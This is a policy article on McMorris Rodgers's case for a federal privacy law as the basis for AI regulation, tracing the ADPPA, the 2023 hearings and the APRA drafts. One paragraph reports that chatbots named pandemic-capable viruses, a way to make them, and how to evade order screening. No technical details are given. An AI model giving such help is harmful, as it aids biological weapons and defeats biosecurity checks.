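# Cathy McMorris Rodgers on federal privacy law as the foundation for AI regulation

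## McMorris Rodgers, her committee and the privacy bill of 2022

Cathy McMorris Rodgers is a Republican who represented eastern Washington State in the US House of Representatives from January 2005 to January 2025. She chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee in her last two years there, and she argued that Congress should pass a national data privacy law before any law on artificial intelligence. She wanted a comprehensive privacy law, meaning one that covers personal data across the whole economy, which the United States did not have while she was in office. Her first serious attempt at one was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), H.R. 8152, which she negotiated in 2022 with the committee's Democratic chair. Her second attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, borrowed from the ADPPA, as the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act*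 (2024) notes, so the earlier bill is the best guide to what she meant by a privacy law.

### Her career and her committee

McMorris Rodgers entered the Washington state legislature by appointment in 1994 and led the Republican minority in its lower house before winning a seat in Congress in 2004. There she rose first through the party, chairing the House Republican Conference, the organization of all House Republicans, from 2013 to 2019. Roll Call's *Energy and Commerce Chair Rodgers won't run again* (2024) describes a turn in 2018 from that more political role toward policy. In 2020 Republicans chose her as "ranking member", their senior member, on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and she held that post through 2021 and 2022 while Democrats had the majority. She became the first woman to chair the committee in January 2023, after Republicans won the House. In February 2024 she announced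 that she would not run again, although party rules would have let her remain the committee's top Republican for another two years.

The chair of a House committee largely decides which bills get a hearing and a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. Energy and Commerce dates from 1795 and is the oldest legislative committee in Congress, according to The Spokesman-Review's *House Energy and Commerce Committee honors Cathy McMorris Rodgers with portrait*. House rules give it jurisdiction over consumer protection, interstate commerce, communications, energy and most health policy. It also oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Privacy falls to the committee because US law treats how companies handle personal data mostly as a consumer protection matter.

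Much of AI policy comes before the committee in the same way. A chatbot is a consumer product sold across state lines, a diagnostic model is a health product, and data centers need electricity. Other committees handle other parts of AI policy. The Judiciary Committee handles copyright, for example, and the Science Committee handles federal research and technical standards. This division probably made a privacy-first view of AI more natural for an Energy and Commerce chair than for the chair of another committee.

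### What federal law covered in 2022

In 2022, federal privacy law was a set of separate statutes for different sectors. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), lists the main ones. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act protects information collected by health care providers, health plans, clearinghouses and their business associates. Two financial statutes bind banks, other financial institutions and credit reporting agencies. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers data about children aged 12 and under on online services directed to children. Other laws cover student records and the misuse of genetic data by employers and insurers.

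Under most of these laws, protection depended on who held the data. A diagnosis in a hospital's files had federal protection, but the same diagnosis typed into a wellness app generally did not, because the app's maker was not a health care provider or one of its associates. Retailers, social networks, advertising firms and data brokers (companies that trade in data about people they do not deal with) also mostly fell outside the sector laws.

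For these companies the only general federal rule was the FTC's power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. To prove that a practice was unfair, the agency had to show that it caused a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. To prove deception, it had to show that a company had broken its own promises about data, and no federal law required a company to make any. The remedies were also weak. The FTC could rarely seek a civil penalty for a first offense, and in April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that section 13(b) of the FTC Act did not allow the agency to recover money for consumers. In practice the country relied on what privacy lawyers call notice and choice, in which a company discloses its practices in a privacy policy and the user consents or opts out.

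California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had meanwhile passed comprehensive privacy laws of their own. These laws differed in scope and enforcement, and McMorris Rodgers, like many others, called the result a patchwork. The committee report cites an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that complying with such laws outside their home states could cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. The estimate assumes that every state passes such a law, but only five had done so by 2022.

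### Who and what the bill covered

The ADPPA would have applied to nearly every private organization that decides why and how to collect, process or transfer personal data. It would have covered nonprofits and telecommunications carriers, over which the FTC's ordinary powers are limited, but not government bodies. Companies that handle data on someone else's instructions, such as cloud storage firms, would have had separate and somewhat lighter duties.

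"Covered data" meant information that identifies a person or could reasonably be linked to a person or their device. The definition excluded de-identified data, most data that employers hold about employees and job applicants, and publicly available information. Publicly available information included websites open to all members of the public, even those that require a log-in or a fee, unless the person had restricted the information to a specific audience. A developer gathering text from open web pages to train a language model could therefore have collected much of it outside the bill's rules. The exclusion did not apply to biometric information or to public information that a company had combined with covered data.

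Many duties depended on size or line of business:

| Category | Threshold | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Small and midsize business | Over the past three years: average annual revenue of $41 million or less, data on no more than 200,000 people a year (payment data aside), and no more than half of revenue from transferring data | Exempt from most of the detailed security rules and from data export; may delete data instead of correcting it |
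| Large data holder | Annual revenue of $250 million or more, data on more than 5 million people or devices, and sensitive data on more than 200,000 | Algorithm impact assessments; yearly certification of compliance by an executive |
| High-impact social media company | Annual revenue of $3 billion or more and 300 million monthly users in at least three of the past 12 months | Strictest standard for knowing that a user is a minor |
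| Third-party collecting entity (data broker) | More than half of revenue from data it did not collect directly from people, or revenue from such data on more than 5 million people | Public notice; registration with the FTC if it handles data on more than 5,000 people or devices |

### Limits on collection and use

The bill's central rule was data minimization. A company could collect, process or transfer covered data only as far as was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product the person had asked for, or to serve one of 17 permitted purposes. These included billing, security, fraud prevention, legal obligations, product recalls and public-interest research. The bill prohibited any other use, even with the person's consent, according to the committee report. This departed from notice and choice, under which a company can do almost anything it discloses and the user accepts.

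None of the 17 purposes mentioned training an AI model. The closest one let a company use data it had lawfully collected to develop or improve the product "for which such data was collected". On a plain reading, the maker of an email program could have used its customers' messages to improve that program only within the tighter limits on private communications. It would have struggled to justify using them to build an unrelated product. The bill left the FTC to issue guidance on the phrase "reasonably necessary", and it is impossible to know how strictly the FTC and the courts would have read it.

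The bill gave stronger protection to sixteen categories of "sensitive covered data". They included health information, Social Security numbers, financial account numbers, biometric and genetic data, private messages, log-in credentials, race, religion, and location precise to within 1,850 feet. A company could collect or process such data only where "strictly necessary" for a requested service or for most of the permitted purposes. It could pass the data to a third party only with the person's affirmative express consent or under a few exceptions. The company had to ask for consent in a clear, standalone request that was as easy to refuse as to accept, and it could not infer consent from silence or continued use.

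The bill listed targeted advertising among the 17 permitted purposes and let people opt out of it. But its definition of sensitive data also included a person's online activity over time and across other companies' websites, and companies could not process sensitive data for advertising. The bill would thus have cut off much of the data used to target ads.

### Rights, minors and security

The bill would have given individuals the right to see, correct, delete and export the data a company held on them. Large data holders had 45 days to answer a request, most other companies 60 and small ones 90, with one possible extension of 45 days. The first two uses of each right in a year were free. People could also opt out of the transfer of their data to third parties, and the FTC had 18 months to set up or recognize a single mechanism, such as a browser setting, for sending all these opt-outs at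 once. A separate "Do Not Collect" request would have reached every registered data broker except credit reporting agencies. Brokers that failed to register faced a fine of $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year, which is trivial for a large broker, though the bill's other penalties still applied.

The bill's rules for minors covered everyone under 17, while existing law covered only children under 13. Companies could not target advertising at minors, and they needed consent from the minor or a parent to transfer the minor's data to a third party. Both rules depended on what the company knew about the person's age. The largest social media companies were liable if they should have known the person was a minor, other large data holders if they willfully disregarded the person's age, and all other companies only if they actually knew. Smaller companies therefore had little reason to find out how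 old their users were.

The bill required companies to maintain security safeguards that were reasonable for their size and the sensitivity of their data. These included checking systems for vulnerabilities, training staff, planning for breaches, and deleting data once it was no longer necessary for its original purpose. Privacy policies had to disclose whether any of the data was accessible in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

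### Discrimination and algorithms

Section 207 of the bill dealt with AI directly. Its first part, the civil rights provision, barred companies from using covered data in a way that denies people equal access to goods or services because of their sex, race, color, national origin, religion or disability. Companies could still use data to test their own systems for discrimination or to diversify a pool of applicants or customers. Existing civil rights laws covered areas such as housing and employment, but according to the committee report, no federal law banned every discriminatory use of personal data.

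The second part concerned "covered algorithms", which were systems that used machine learning, other AI techniques or similarly complex methods to make decisions involving covered data, or to help people make them. The definition included systems that ranked or recommended content. The bill set two duties for covered algorithms.

- **Impact assessment.** A large data holder whose algorithm posed "a consequential risk of harm" had to write an assessment within two years of enactment and every year after that. It had to describe the system's design, purpose, training data and outputs, and explain why the system was necessary and proportionate to its purpose. It also had to set out the company's steps against potential harms, including harm to minors, unfair access to housing, jobs, health care, insurance or credit, and unequal effects by race, sex or political party registration.
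- **Design evaluation.** Any company that knowingly developed an algorithm to help make a "consequential decision" using covered data had to evaluate its design and training data before deployment. This duty had no size threshold.

Under the bill, a small vendor that supplied tenant-screening software to a rental website with 10 million users would have had to evaluate the software before releasing it. The website would have had to assess the software every year if it also met the revenue and sensitive-data thresholds. Both companies would have had to send their documents to the FTC within 30 days of finishing them, and to Congress on request. They could have chosen whether to publish a summary, and neither would have needed the FTC's approval to release or use the software.

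The bill defined 40 terms but left out "consequential risk" and "consequential decision", so the reach of both duties would have depended heavily on FTC guidance and on the agency's power to exempt low-risk systems. The list of harms includes employment, but the bill's definition of covered data excluded information that an employer collects from job applicants solely for hiring, so the bill probably applied less to hiring software than the list suggests. The drafters were also writing before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The committee report's examples of harmful algorithms come from home lending and social media, and the section does not address the broader abilities of a general-purpose model.

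### Negotiation and the committee vote

Earlier privacy bills had stalled over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, and the private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law without waiting for a regulator to act. In November 2021 the committee's Republicans, with McMorris Rodgers as their senior member, had released a draft that overrode state privacy laws and allowed no private suits. The ADPPA overrode most such laws but allowed some suits after a delay, a considerable shift from her earlier position. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) reports that commentators saw novel compromises on both issues.

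McMorris Rodgers made the deal with two of the other three leaders of the relevant committees, Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House committee, and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. They released a discussion draft on June 3, 2022, as the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2022) recorded at the time. The fourth leader was Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from McMorris Rodgers's own state, who chaired the Senate committee. She had her own privacy bill and opposed several provisions of this one, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. She complained of "major enforcement holes" and of a missing duty of loyalty. The ADPPA had a title called "Duty of Loyalty", but it required data minimization and prohibited specific practices, whereas Cantwell's bill would have banned harmful uses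 of data in general.

The House still moved quickly. At a hearing on June 14, Bertram Lee (2022) of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, testified that the draft was more comprehensive than any of the five state laws and compared favorably with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, but he wanted more work on specific provisions. Pallone introduced the bill on June 21 with McMorris Rodgers and the two leaders of the consumer protection subcommittee, Democrat Jan Schakowsky and Republican Gus Bilirakis. The subcommittee approved it two days later. On July 20, less than seven weeks after the draft became public, the full committee voted 53–2 to send the bill to the House.

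The vote showed that a committee with members from across both parties could agree on a detailed privacy law, but it did not settle whether the House or Senate would. California officials objected to losing their state's stronger rules, and Cantwell still did not support the bill. On August 25, 48 public interest groups urged House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to move it forward, warning that failing to act might "forestall progress on this issue for years to come". The House never voted on it. The committee filed its report on December 30, and the bill expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2023, the day McMorris Rodgers became chair.

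## Her case for passing a privacy law before an AI law

On September 19, 2023, McMorris Rodgers said in a recorded speech to Forum Global's Data Privacy Conference USA in Washington, D.C., that Congress should pass a privacy law before any AI legislation. The week before, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had convened technology executives to discuss AI's risks and benefits. IAPP's *US Rep. McMorris Rodgers* (2023), published the day after the speech, describes her worry that lawmakers would lose focus on privacy law, "the foundation for any AI efforts". The Record's *Federal privacy legislation is the 'foundation for any AI efforts'* quotes her next sentence: "It is paramount that we do this before jumping into any AI legislation."

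Her spokesman, Sean Kelly, criticized Schumer's meeting more bluntly. He told Roll Call that it had dealt with "controls, and even licensing", but had not dealt enough with companies feeding Americans' personal data into AI "without their knowledge", in an article the Heinrich Böll Foundation republished as *Data Privacy Law Seen as Needed Precursor to AI Regulation* (2023). The article also quotes John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who chaired the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee, calling data privacy the foundation of public trust in AI. One can agree with Hickenlooper without wanting to hold back every AI bill until a privacy law passes, as McMorris Rodgers was asking.

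### The argument and its premises

She never set out her case step by step, but her statements from 2023 add up to an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems run on data.
2. Much personal data in the United States has no federal protection.
3. Rules on how companies collect, transfer and store data therefore reach AI at its source.
4. A country without such rules leaves China to set the standards.

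McMorris Rodgers said in October 2023 that "data is the lifeblood of artificial intelligence," according to the law blog Privacy World (2023). According to MeriTalk, her subcommittee chair, Gus Bilirakis, added that AI applications of every kind depend on "properly permissioned information". Machine learning uncontroversially depends on data, but this proves less about privacy than it might seem to, because developers also train models on computer code, weather records, protein structures and much else that is not about any identifiable person.

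The United States had no general federal privacy law. At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in April 2023, Rodgers pointed to the separate statutes for health, financial and children's data (*Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at E&C's Sixth Hearing on Data Privacy*). In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), Amba Kak, who directed the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, showed what the lack of a general law meant for AI. Italy's privacy regulator had temporarily banned ChatGPT over the mass collection of data behind it, and lifted the ban after OpenAI became more transparent and let users keep their conversations out of training. American agencies had no comparable law. The FTC did fine Amazon for keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and using them to improve its algorithm, but it could rely on the children's privacy statute, which had no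 equivalent for adults.

The best evidence for the third premise is an Illinois biometric privacy law that requires companies to get consent before they collect people's faceprints. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI under that law. Clearview claimed to have taken more than 10 billion faceprints from online photos. Kak told the committee that the settlement permanently bars the company from offering that database to most businesses and private actors. The law therefore closed most of the private market for an AI product, even though it regulates data collection and doesn't mention AI.

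The same approach would have worked less well on chatbots. Kelly said that the data minimization McMorris Rodgers wanted would stop large technology companies from collecting data without limit to "feed it to their AI algorithms". But staff on McMorris Rodgers's own House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote in *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that developers of large models rely mostly on data harvested from the internet. The ADPPA would have covered Clearview's faceprints, but it exempted public information, which includes much of the text used to train ChatGPT.

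The premise about China is the hardest to assess. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers*, McMorris Rodgers recalled that the committee's first privacy hearing of 2023 was about keeping "America's global competitive edge against China". The reasoning seems to be that a single national standard would make AI companies' obligations predictable, earn the public's trust, and give other countries a democratic model to copy. The staff memo supports the point about predictability, describing the lack of a national standard as "hampering AI developers, innovators, and creators". But a law that limits data collection would also leave American developers with less data, and the memo does not estimate how the two effects compare. In privacy law, moreover, the United States was losing influence to Europe rather than China. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already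 bound every large American technology company that operated there. McMorris Rodgers criticized that law and thought copying it would hurt small businesses.

### From a health app to an insurance score

Her preferred bill would have applied, for example, if the maker of a diabetes app sold a data firm the blood sugar and medication records that a woman had entered. The firm could combine her records with millions of others to train a model that predicts early death, and a life insurer could buy the model to score applicants. In 2023 no federal health privacy law covered such an app. If the app's privacy policy disclosed the sale, the FTC could have objected only by proving that the practice was unfair.

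Under the ADPPA, the app could still have collected the log, because glucose readings would easily have passed the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data. It probably could not have collected the woman's precise location unless a feature required it.

The bill would have made the most difference to the sale. The app's maker would have needed the user's express consent. Under the committee report's interpretation, even consent would not have made the sale legal, because training an insurance model was neither a service she had requested nor a permitted purpose. That objection would not have applied if the maker had sent her data to the insurer because she had asked the app to find her a quote. Data brokers, which McMorris Rodgers described as "harvesting people's data" in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers*, would also have had to honor requests to stop collecting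 data.

If the data firm had obtained the log anyway, it could not lawfully have trained the model on it. The bill let companies use data to improve the product they had collected it for, which was the diabetes app. But the bill did not cover de-identified data, so the app's maker could have removed the names and device numbers, met the bill's conditions for de-identification, and sold the rest. A model trained on those records might predict deaths just as well, because the insurer needs to know only who the current applicant is.

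The scoring itself would have remained legal. Because applicants request a policy, an insurer could have used the relevant information they supplied. The firm that built the model would have had to conduct a design evaluation. A large enough insurer would have had to conduct a yearly impact assessment if the model posed a consequential risk of harm. It is unclear whether charging a higher premium for diabetes would have counted as disability discrimination under the civil rights provision.

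The woman could also have asked each company for her data and told it to delete her file. Deletion would not have undone the training, so the bill would have protected her best before the model was built. Jon Leibowitz (2023), in *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation*, warned the committee that AI makes it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, for people to find and delete what a system has on them.

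Some of the most serious dangers of AI involve no personal data, and the committee's memo lists several. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had no science background used chatbots to identify four viruses that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had also named a way to make the viruses and suggested how to get past the screening of orders. A chatbot can learn this from published science, which the ADPPA did not restrict. The memo also describes attackers using AI against energy infrastructure, and Chinese-made equipment with hidden weaknesses that would make sabotage easier. Voice cloning does involve personal data, because a recording of someone's voice is personal data, but a criminal who uses it to impersonate a relative is already breaking the law and is unlikely to ask for consent.

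### The hearings of autumn 2023

McMorris Rodgers made her argument across five AI hearings between October and December, one for each of four subcommittees and a last one for the full committee. The first, held on October 18 before the Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce, was also the committee's seventh hearing on data privacy that year. She called a national privacy standard a "first step towards a safe and prosperous AI future". The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Safeguarding Data and Innovation"* (2023) lists five witnesses: Kak; Leibowitz; Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software industry group; Raffi Krikorian of the Emerson Collective; and the actor and screenwriter Clark Gregg, who appeared for the performers' union SAG-AFTRA.

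Leibowitz, who chaired the FTC from 2009 to 2013, disclosed that he had invested in a privacy technology company and an AI compliance company, both of which might gain from new rules. He called privacy law a "critical first step" and argued for passing it first because the committee had already written a bill "entirely" within its jurisdiction, whereas a comprehensive AI law might be years away. He also counted three of the White House's five AI principles as core parts of the ADPPA: data privacy, safe and effective systems, and protection from algorithmic discrimination.

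He did not think that privacy law would be enough. The FTC could probably stop a company that had used an AI-generated Tom Hanks to sell a dental plan, he said, but its powers extend only to commerce, and a deceptive deepfake is not always commercial. He also said that Congress "can and should" work on an AI framework while it worked on privacy. This seriously qualifies his support for McMorris Rodgers, though he agreed with her that a privacy law would be ready first.

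Kak went further than either of them in one respect. She told the committee that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation", and that privacy, consumer protection and competition law already supplied many of the tools governments needed. In her view, starting from scratch would mostly help the largest companies, which would gain time and a say in the new rules. As an example of existing law applied to AI, she cited ride-hailing drivers who had used their right to see their own data to challenge automated firing in an Amsterdam appeals court. Alex LaCasse, in *US House subcommittee dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations*, reports that Kak thought the ADPPA and existing powers could provide adequate baseline protection without a separate AI law. McMorris Rodgers presented privacy law as the first stage of AI policy, whereas Kak thought it could provide much of the necessary regulation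 if the rules were strict.

Kak's conditions included limits on what a company collects from its own users and on reusing that data to train AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold vast amounts of data from their own services, so a law that restricted only sales between companies could leave them further ahead of smaller rivals. She also worried that impact assessments would become a "checkbox exercise" unless independent experts carried them out and companies had to abandon systems that were bound to cause harm. The ADPPA let companies assess themselves. Espinel defended self-assessment at the hearing, saying that outside audits did not yet have an accredited body or agreed standard. Kak answered that companies would be "grading their own homework".

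The October 19 hearing was about energy and had little to do with personal data. The witnesses included Edward Abbo of the software company C3 AI, the former Energy Department official Paul Dabbar, and Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairs Rodgers and Duncan Announce Hearing on Unlocking AI's Potential* (2023), McMorris Rodgers and the subcommittee chair, Jeff Duncan, said that AI could make energy cheaper and more reliable, and that Congress needed to understand the risks, "including for cybersecurity". According to the staff memo's later summary, the witnesses thought AI could be used both to defend the power grid and to attack it.

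At a communications subcommittee hearing on November 14, McMorris Rodgers again called for a national privacy standard, as did the subcommittee's chair, Bob Latta, and Frank Pallone, now the full committee's senior Democrat (Akin Gump, *House Energy and Commerce Committee's Communications and Technology Subcommittee Holds Hearing*, 2023). The witnesses included Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution (*Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, 2023) and Courtney Lang of the technology trade group ITI, who said that AI could improve the government's maps of broadband coverage (Broadband Breakfast, *House Subcommittee Witnesses Disagree on AI for Broadband Maps*, 2023).

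The AAMC, the medical colleges' association, reported that the November 29 health hearing included speakers from HCA Healthcare, the Johns Hopkins medical school, UC San Diego Health, Siemens Healthineers and Transcarent. McMorris Rodgers used the hearing to promote the ADPPA. She also raised a concern, shared by the subcommittee chair, Brett Guthrie, that datasets built on quality-adjusted life years could exclude people from care, according to Axios (2023). This measure counts the years a treatment adds to a patient's life but gives less weight to years in poorer health. An extra year for someone with a serious chronic illness or disability can therefore count for less than a year for a healthy person, and a model trained on such figures could rank that patient's treatment lower.

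Data minimization would do nothing about this. A hospital could collect every record lawfully, keep it secure, and still build a system that undervalues disabled patients. The parts of the ADPPA that might have helped were the civil rights provision and the rules on algorithms, which govern what a system does to people. In an announcement before the hearing, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Chairs Rodgers and Guthrie Announce Subcommittee Hearing on AI* (2023), she and Guthrie had also said that AI should not replace doctors' clinical judgment. She raised this concern, which is also about AI itself, before Congress had passed a privacy law.

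The full committee held its first AI hearing on December 13, with witnesses Helena Fu from the Department of Energy, Saif Khan from the Department of Commerce, and Micky Tripathi from the Department of Health and Human Services. Before the hearing, McMorris Rodgers said that the earlier hearings had "reinforced that a national data privacy standard is foundational", according to Axios (2023). The October 18 hearing supports that conclusion, but the energy hearing had little bearing on it, and the health hearing had exposed a problem that needed other rules. In *Pallone Opening Remarks at Hearing with Biden Administration Officials* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2023), Pallone called privacy legislation the "bedrock of any AI regulation" but specified that it had to include "algorithmic accountability principles", which covers the health problem better than McMorris Rodgers's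 wording did.

### The dispute over Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, without waiting for Congress to legislate, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave more than 50 federal entities over 100 specific tasks in areas including safety, competition, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Biden also wanted Congress to pass a privacy law, which McMorris Rodgers welcomed at the November 14 hearing. She said she agreed with him that the best way to secure American leadership in AI was "by first enacting a comprehensive data privacy and security law". Putting privacy first was closer to her position than to Biden's, because his administration, as Leibowitz had noted in October, supported privacy legislation and AI regulation together.

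McMorris Rodgers objected that Biden's AI executive order imposed "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" on developers, according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce chair critiques Biden's AI executive order*. She preferred a "light touch and market-driven approach" with clear guidance for industry. In December she also criticized "unilateral, one-size-fits-all regulations." Her complaint about unilateral action has some merit, since a president can issue an order without a vote in Congress and the next president can cancel it.

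Doris Matsui of California, the senior Democrat on the communications subcommittee, defended the order at the same November hearing. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Matsui (2023) said it would require developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to be more transparent when those models posed a risk to national or economic security. She said it would also produce guidance on authentication to protect people from AI-enabled fraud, and training and best practices against algorithmic discrimination. She wanted both "broad, horizontal rules of the road" and rules for particular industries.

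The charge of duplication is weakest against the transparency requirement, which had no counterpart in the ADPPA. The bill's assessments covered algorithms that used personal data in decisions affecting people, so a developer would not have had to report that its model could help someone make a pathogen. McMorris Rodgers had a better case on discrimination, where the order overlapped with existing civil rights law and her own bill. But much of the order's work there was guidance and training, which is a fairly light burden.

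President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That week he signed another order directing agencies to review their work under Biden's order and rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. FedScoop reported that House Republicans praised the change at a later hearing on AI and competition and promised a "light touch" of their own. McMorris Rodgers had left Congress on January 3. She had wanted a privacy law in place before Washington regulated AI, but Congress had not passed one by the time Trump revoked the order.

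## The bills of 2024: privacy, children's safety and TikTok

McMorris Rodgers made her last attempt at a comprehensive privacy law in 2024. On April 7 she and Maria Cantwell, who had refused to support the ADPPA, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). They called the bill "the best opportunity we've had in decades" to set a national standard, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Chairs Rodgers, Cantwell Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*. That month McMorris Rodgers told Fox News that such a standard was "going to be foundational to AI". The first draft had substantial rules on AI, but by late June she had removed nearly all of them, and the bill died without a vote in the full committee.

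Congress also took up narrower bills on children's safety and on foreign access to Americans' data. The two bills aimed at foreign adversaries were the only parts of McMorris Rodgers's data agenda to become law.

### What the APRA kept and changed

The APRA kept the ADPPA's central rule of data minimization and a fixed list of permitted purposes. The Congressional Research Service counted fifteen purposes in the April draft and sixteen in the May draft. The bill also kept people's rights over their data and data broker registration. The May draft added a provision that would have let people make every registered broker delete the data it held on them with a single request.

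The ADPPA had excused small businesses from some duties, but the APRA exempted them entirely. The version introduced in the House on June 25 exempted firms with average revenue of $40 million or less that handled data on no more than 200,000 people a year and did not sell it.

Two other provisions of the June bill would have affected AI training. A company would have needed express consent to collect a person's faceprint or genetic data, and it could not have sold either for any purpose. Clearview AI could hardly have run its private business under that rule. The other provision, which was more permissive, would have let a company remove the identifying details from data it had lawfully collected in order to "develop or enhance a product or service". The ADPPA had implicitly allowed this by exempting de-identified data, and the APRA made it explicit. An email provider could probably have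 trained an unrelated product on its customers' messages if it could make them anonymous, which is difficult with free text.

### The rules on algorithms, draft by draft

IAPP's *How APRA could affect AI* describes some of the draft's AI provisions as holdovers from the ADPPA. The opt-out from automated decisions was new. The rules changed a good deal between April and June:

| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA, April | APRA, May | APRA, June |
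|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered algorithm | AI and similar systems that make or help make decisions with personal data, including systems that rank content | Much the same, but also covering statistics and other data processing | Only systems that replace or substantially assist human judgment in a consequential decision | No definition |
| Yearly impact assessment | Large data holders, if the algorithm poses a consequential risk of harm | Same | Large data holders, if the algorithm makes a consequential decision | None |
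| Evaluation before release | Algorithms for consequential decisions | All covered algorithms | Algorithms for consequential decisions | None |
| Right to opt out | None | Yes | Yes, with a human decision instead, unless impracticable or too costly | None |
| Civil rights provision | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The April draft of the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* defined a consequential decision, which the ADPPA never did, as a determination or offer, "including through advertisement", about access to housing, jobs, education, health care, insurance, credit or public places. The May draft in the U.S. House narrowed the term to decisions that determine a person's eligibility for one of these things, or that provide or deny it. A system that chose who saw an advertisement for an apartment would have fallen under the April definition but probably not the May one.

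The May draft also stopped covering systems that rank or recommend content, such as social media feeds, which is odd because McMorris Rodgers complained about these algorithms most. The April draft might have required a large platform to assess each year how its feed could harm minors, but the May draft would not have, since a feed does not decide whether anyone gets a job or a loan.

In other respects the May draft was stricter. Companies had to describe how they monitored a system after release, how well it performed, and whether they were using it differently from the way its developer intended. They could choose to hire a certified independent auditor, who could not have worked on the algorithm or have a financial interest in a company that used it. A company that assessed itself had to send the assessment to the Commerce Department, while a company that hired an auditor had only to certify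 that the work was done and keep the auditor's report for five years. This gave companies a reason to choose an outside auditor, which partly answered Amba Kak's complaint about firms assessing themselves, but it also meant that the government would not routinely have seen the auditors' results.

The opt-out would have helped the woman with the diabetes app, whose life insurer wanted to score her with a model. Under the April draft, the insurer had to tell her about the model, explain the range of possible outcomes, and let her refuse its use. The draft did not say what would happen if she refused, so the insurer might have declined to consider her. The May draft fixed this by entitling her to a human decision, but it let the insurer refuse to provide one that would be "prohibitively costly", as long as it explained why. An insurer that had built its whole business on automated scoring would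 have had the best claim to that exception. The opt-out would also have been slow to take effect, since the FTC had two years to write guidance and companies had up to 90 days after that.

Under the June bill, she would have had neither the notice nor the opt-out. The bill still limited what the app's maker could do with her records, but it no longer had a section on how the insurer's model treated her.

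### The civil rights provision and the cancelled vote

At a committee hearing on April 17, every witness agreed that the APRA was the best chance of getting a comprehensive privacy law, the Congressional Research Service reports. The May draft came out only 36 hours before the subcommittee met to vote on it, according to IAPP's *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act clears US House subcommittee*. The subcommittee approved it on May 23 by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

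Axios' *Privacy bills survive E&C subcommittee* (2024) reported that the three most senior House Republicans, Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Majority Whip Tom Emmer, wanted major changes before they would support the bill. Without their support, it had little chance of reaching the House floor.

On June 20, a week before the full committee was due to vote, its leaders released a new draft. After days of rumors about the "civil rights and algorithms" section, IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that it was gone entirely. The draft's table of contents also lacks the opt-out section.

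In the Brookings Institution commentary *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026), Cameron Kerry says that McMorris Rodgers dropped the civil rights provision because some Republicans opposed it. Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) suggested that she may have cut the algorithm rules to satisfy Scalise. Conservatives have long objected to rules on "disparate impact", meaning unequal effects on different groups, whether or not anyone intended them. They argue that such rules push companies to balance their results by race. The April draft was open to this objection because it required large companies to describe their steps against disparate impact.

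The May draft was much less open to it. The drafters had removed the phrase "disparate impact", replaced an exception for "diversifying" a pool of applicants with one for "expanding" it, and deleted an exception for advertising opportunities to underrepresented groups. These edits look like an attempt to keep the section by making it acceptable to conservatives. According to Kerry, a House Republican staff draft from early 2022 also contained the civil rights provision, so the central ban on discrimination was not originally a Democratic demand that Republicans merely tolerated.

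Timing was another argument for cutting the section. The R Street Institute's *Analyzing the Latest Changes to the American Privacy Rights Act* noted that some people preferred to leave algorithm assessments out of the bill and consider them with any AI legislation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also criticized the algorithm rules. Postponing the rules was consistent with McMorris Rodgers's 2023 argument that privacy law should come first. But Congress had no AI law ready to include the deleted rules, so leaving them out of the privacy bill meant, in practice, not having them at all.

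Civil rights groups thought the deletion ruined the bill. *Lawyers' Committee Opposes New Draft of American Privacy Rights Act*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, turned McMorris Rodgers's favorite metaphor against her, calling a privacy law that ignored discrimination "a house with no foundation". It mainly argued that because the bill let companies collect and use data for many purposes without consent, people needed protection against how companies used it. This is a strong point, and her own House committee's 2023 health hearing had exposed the same gap.

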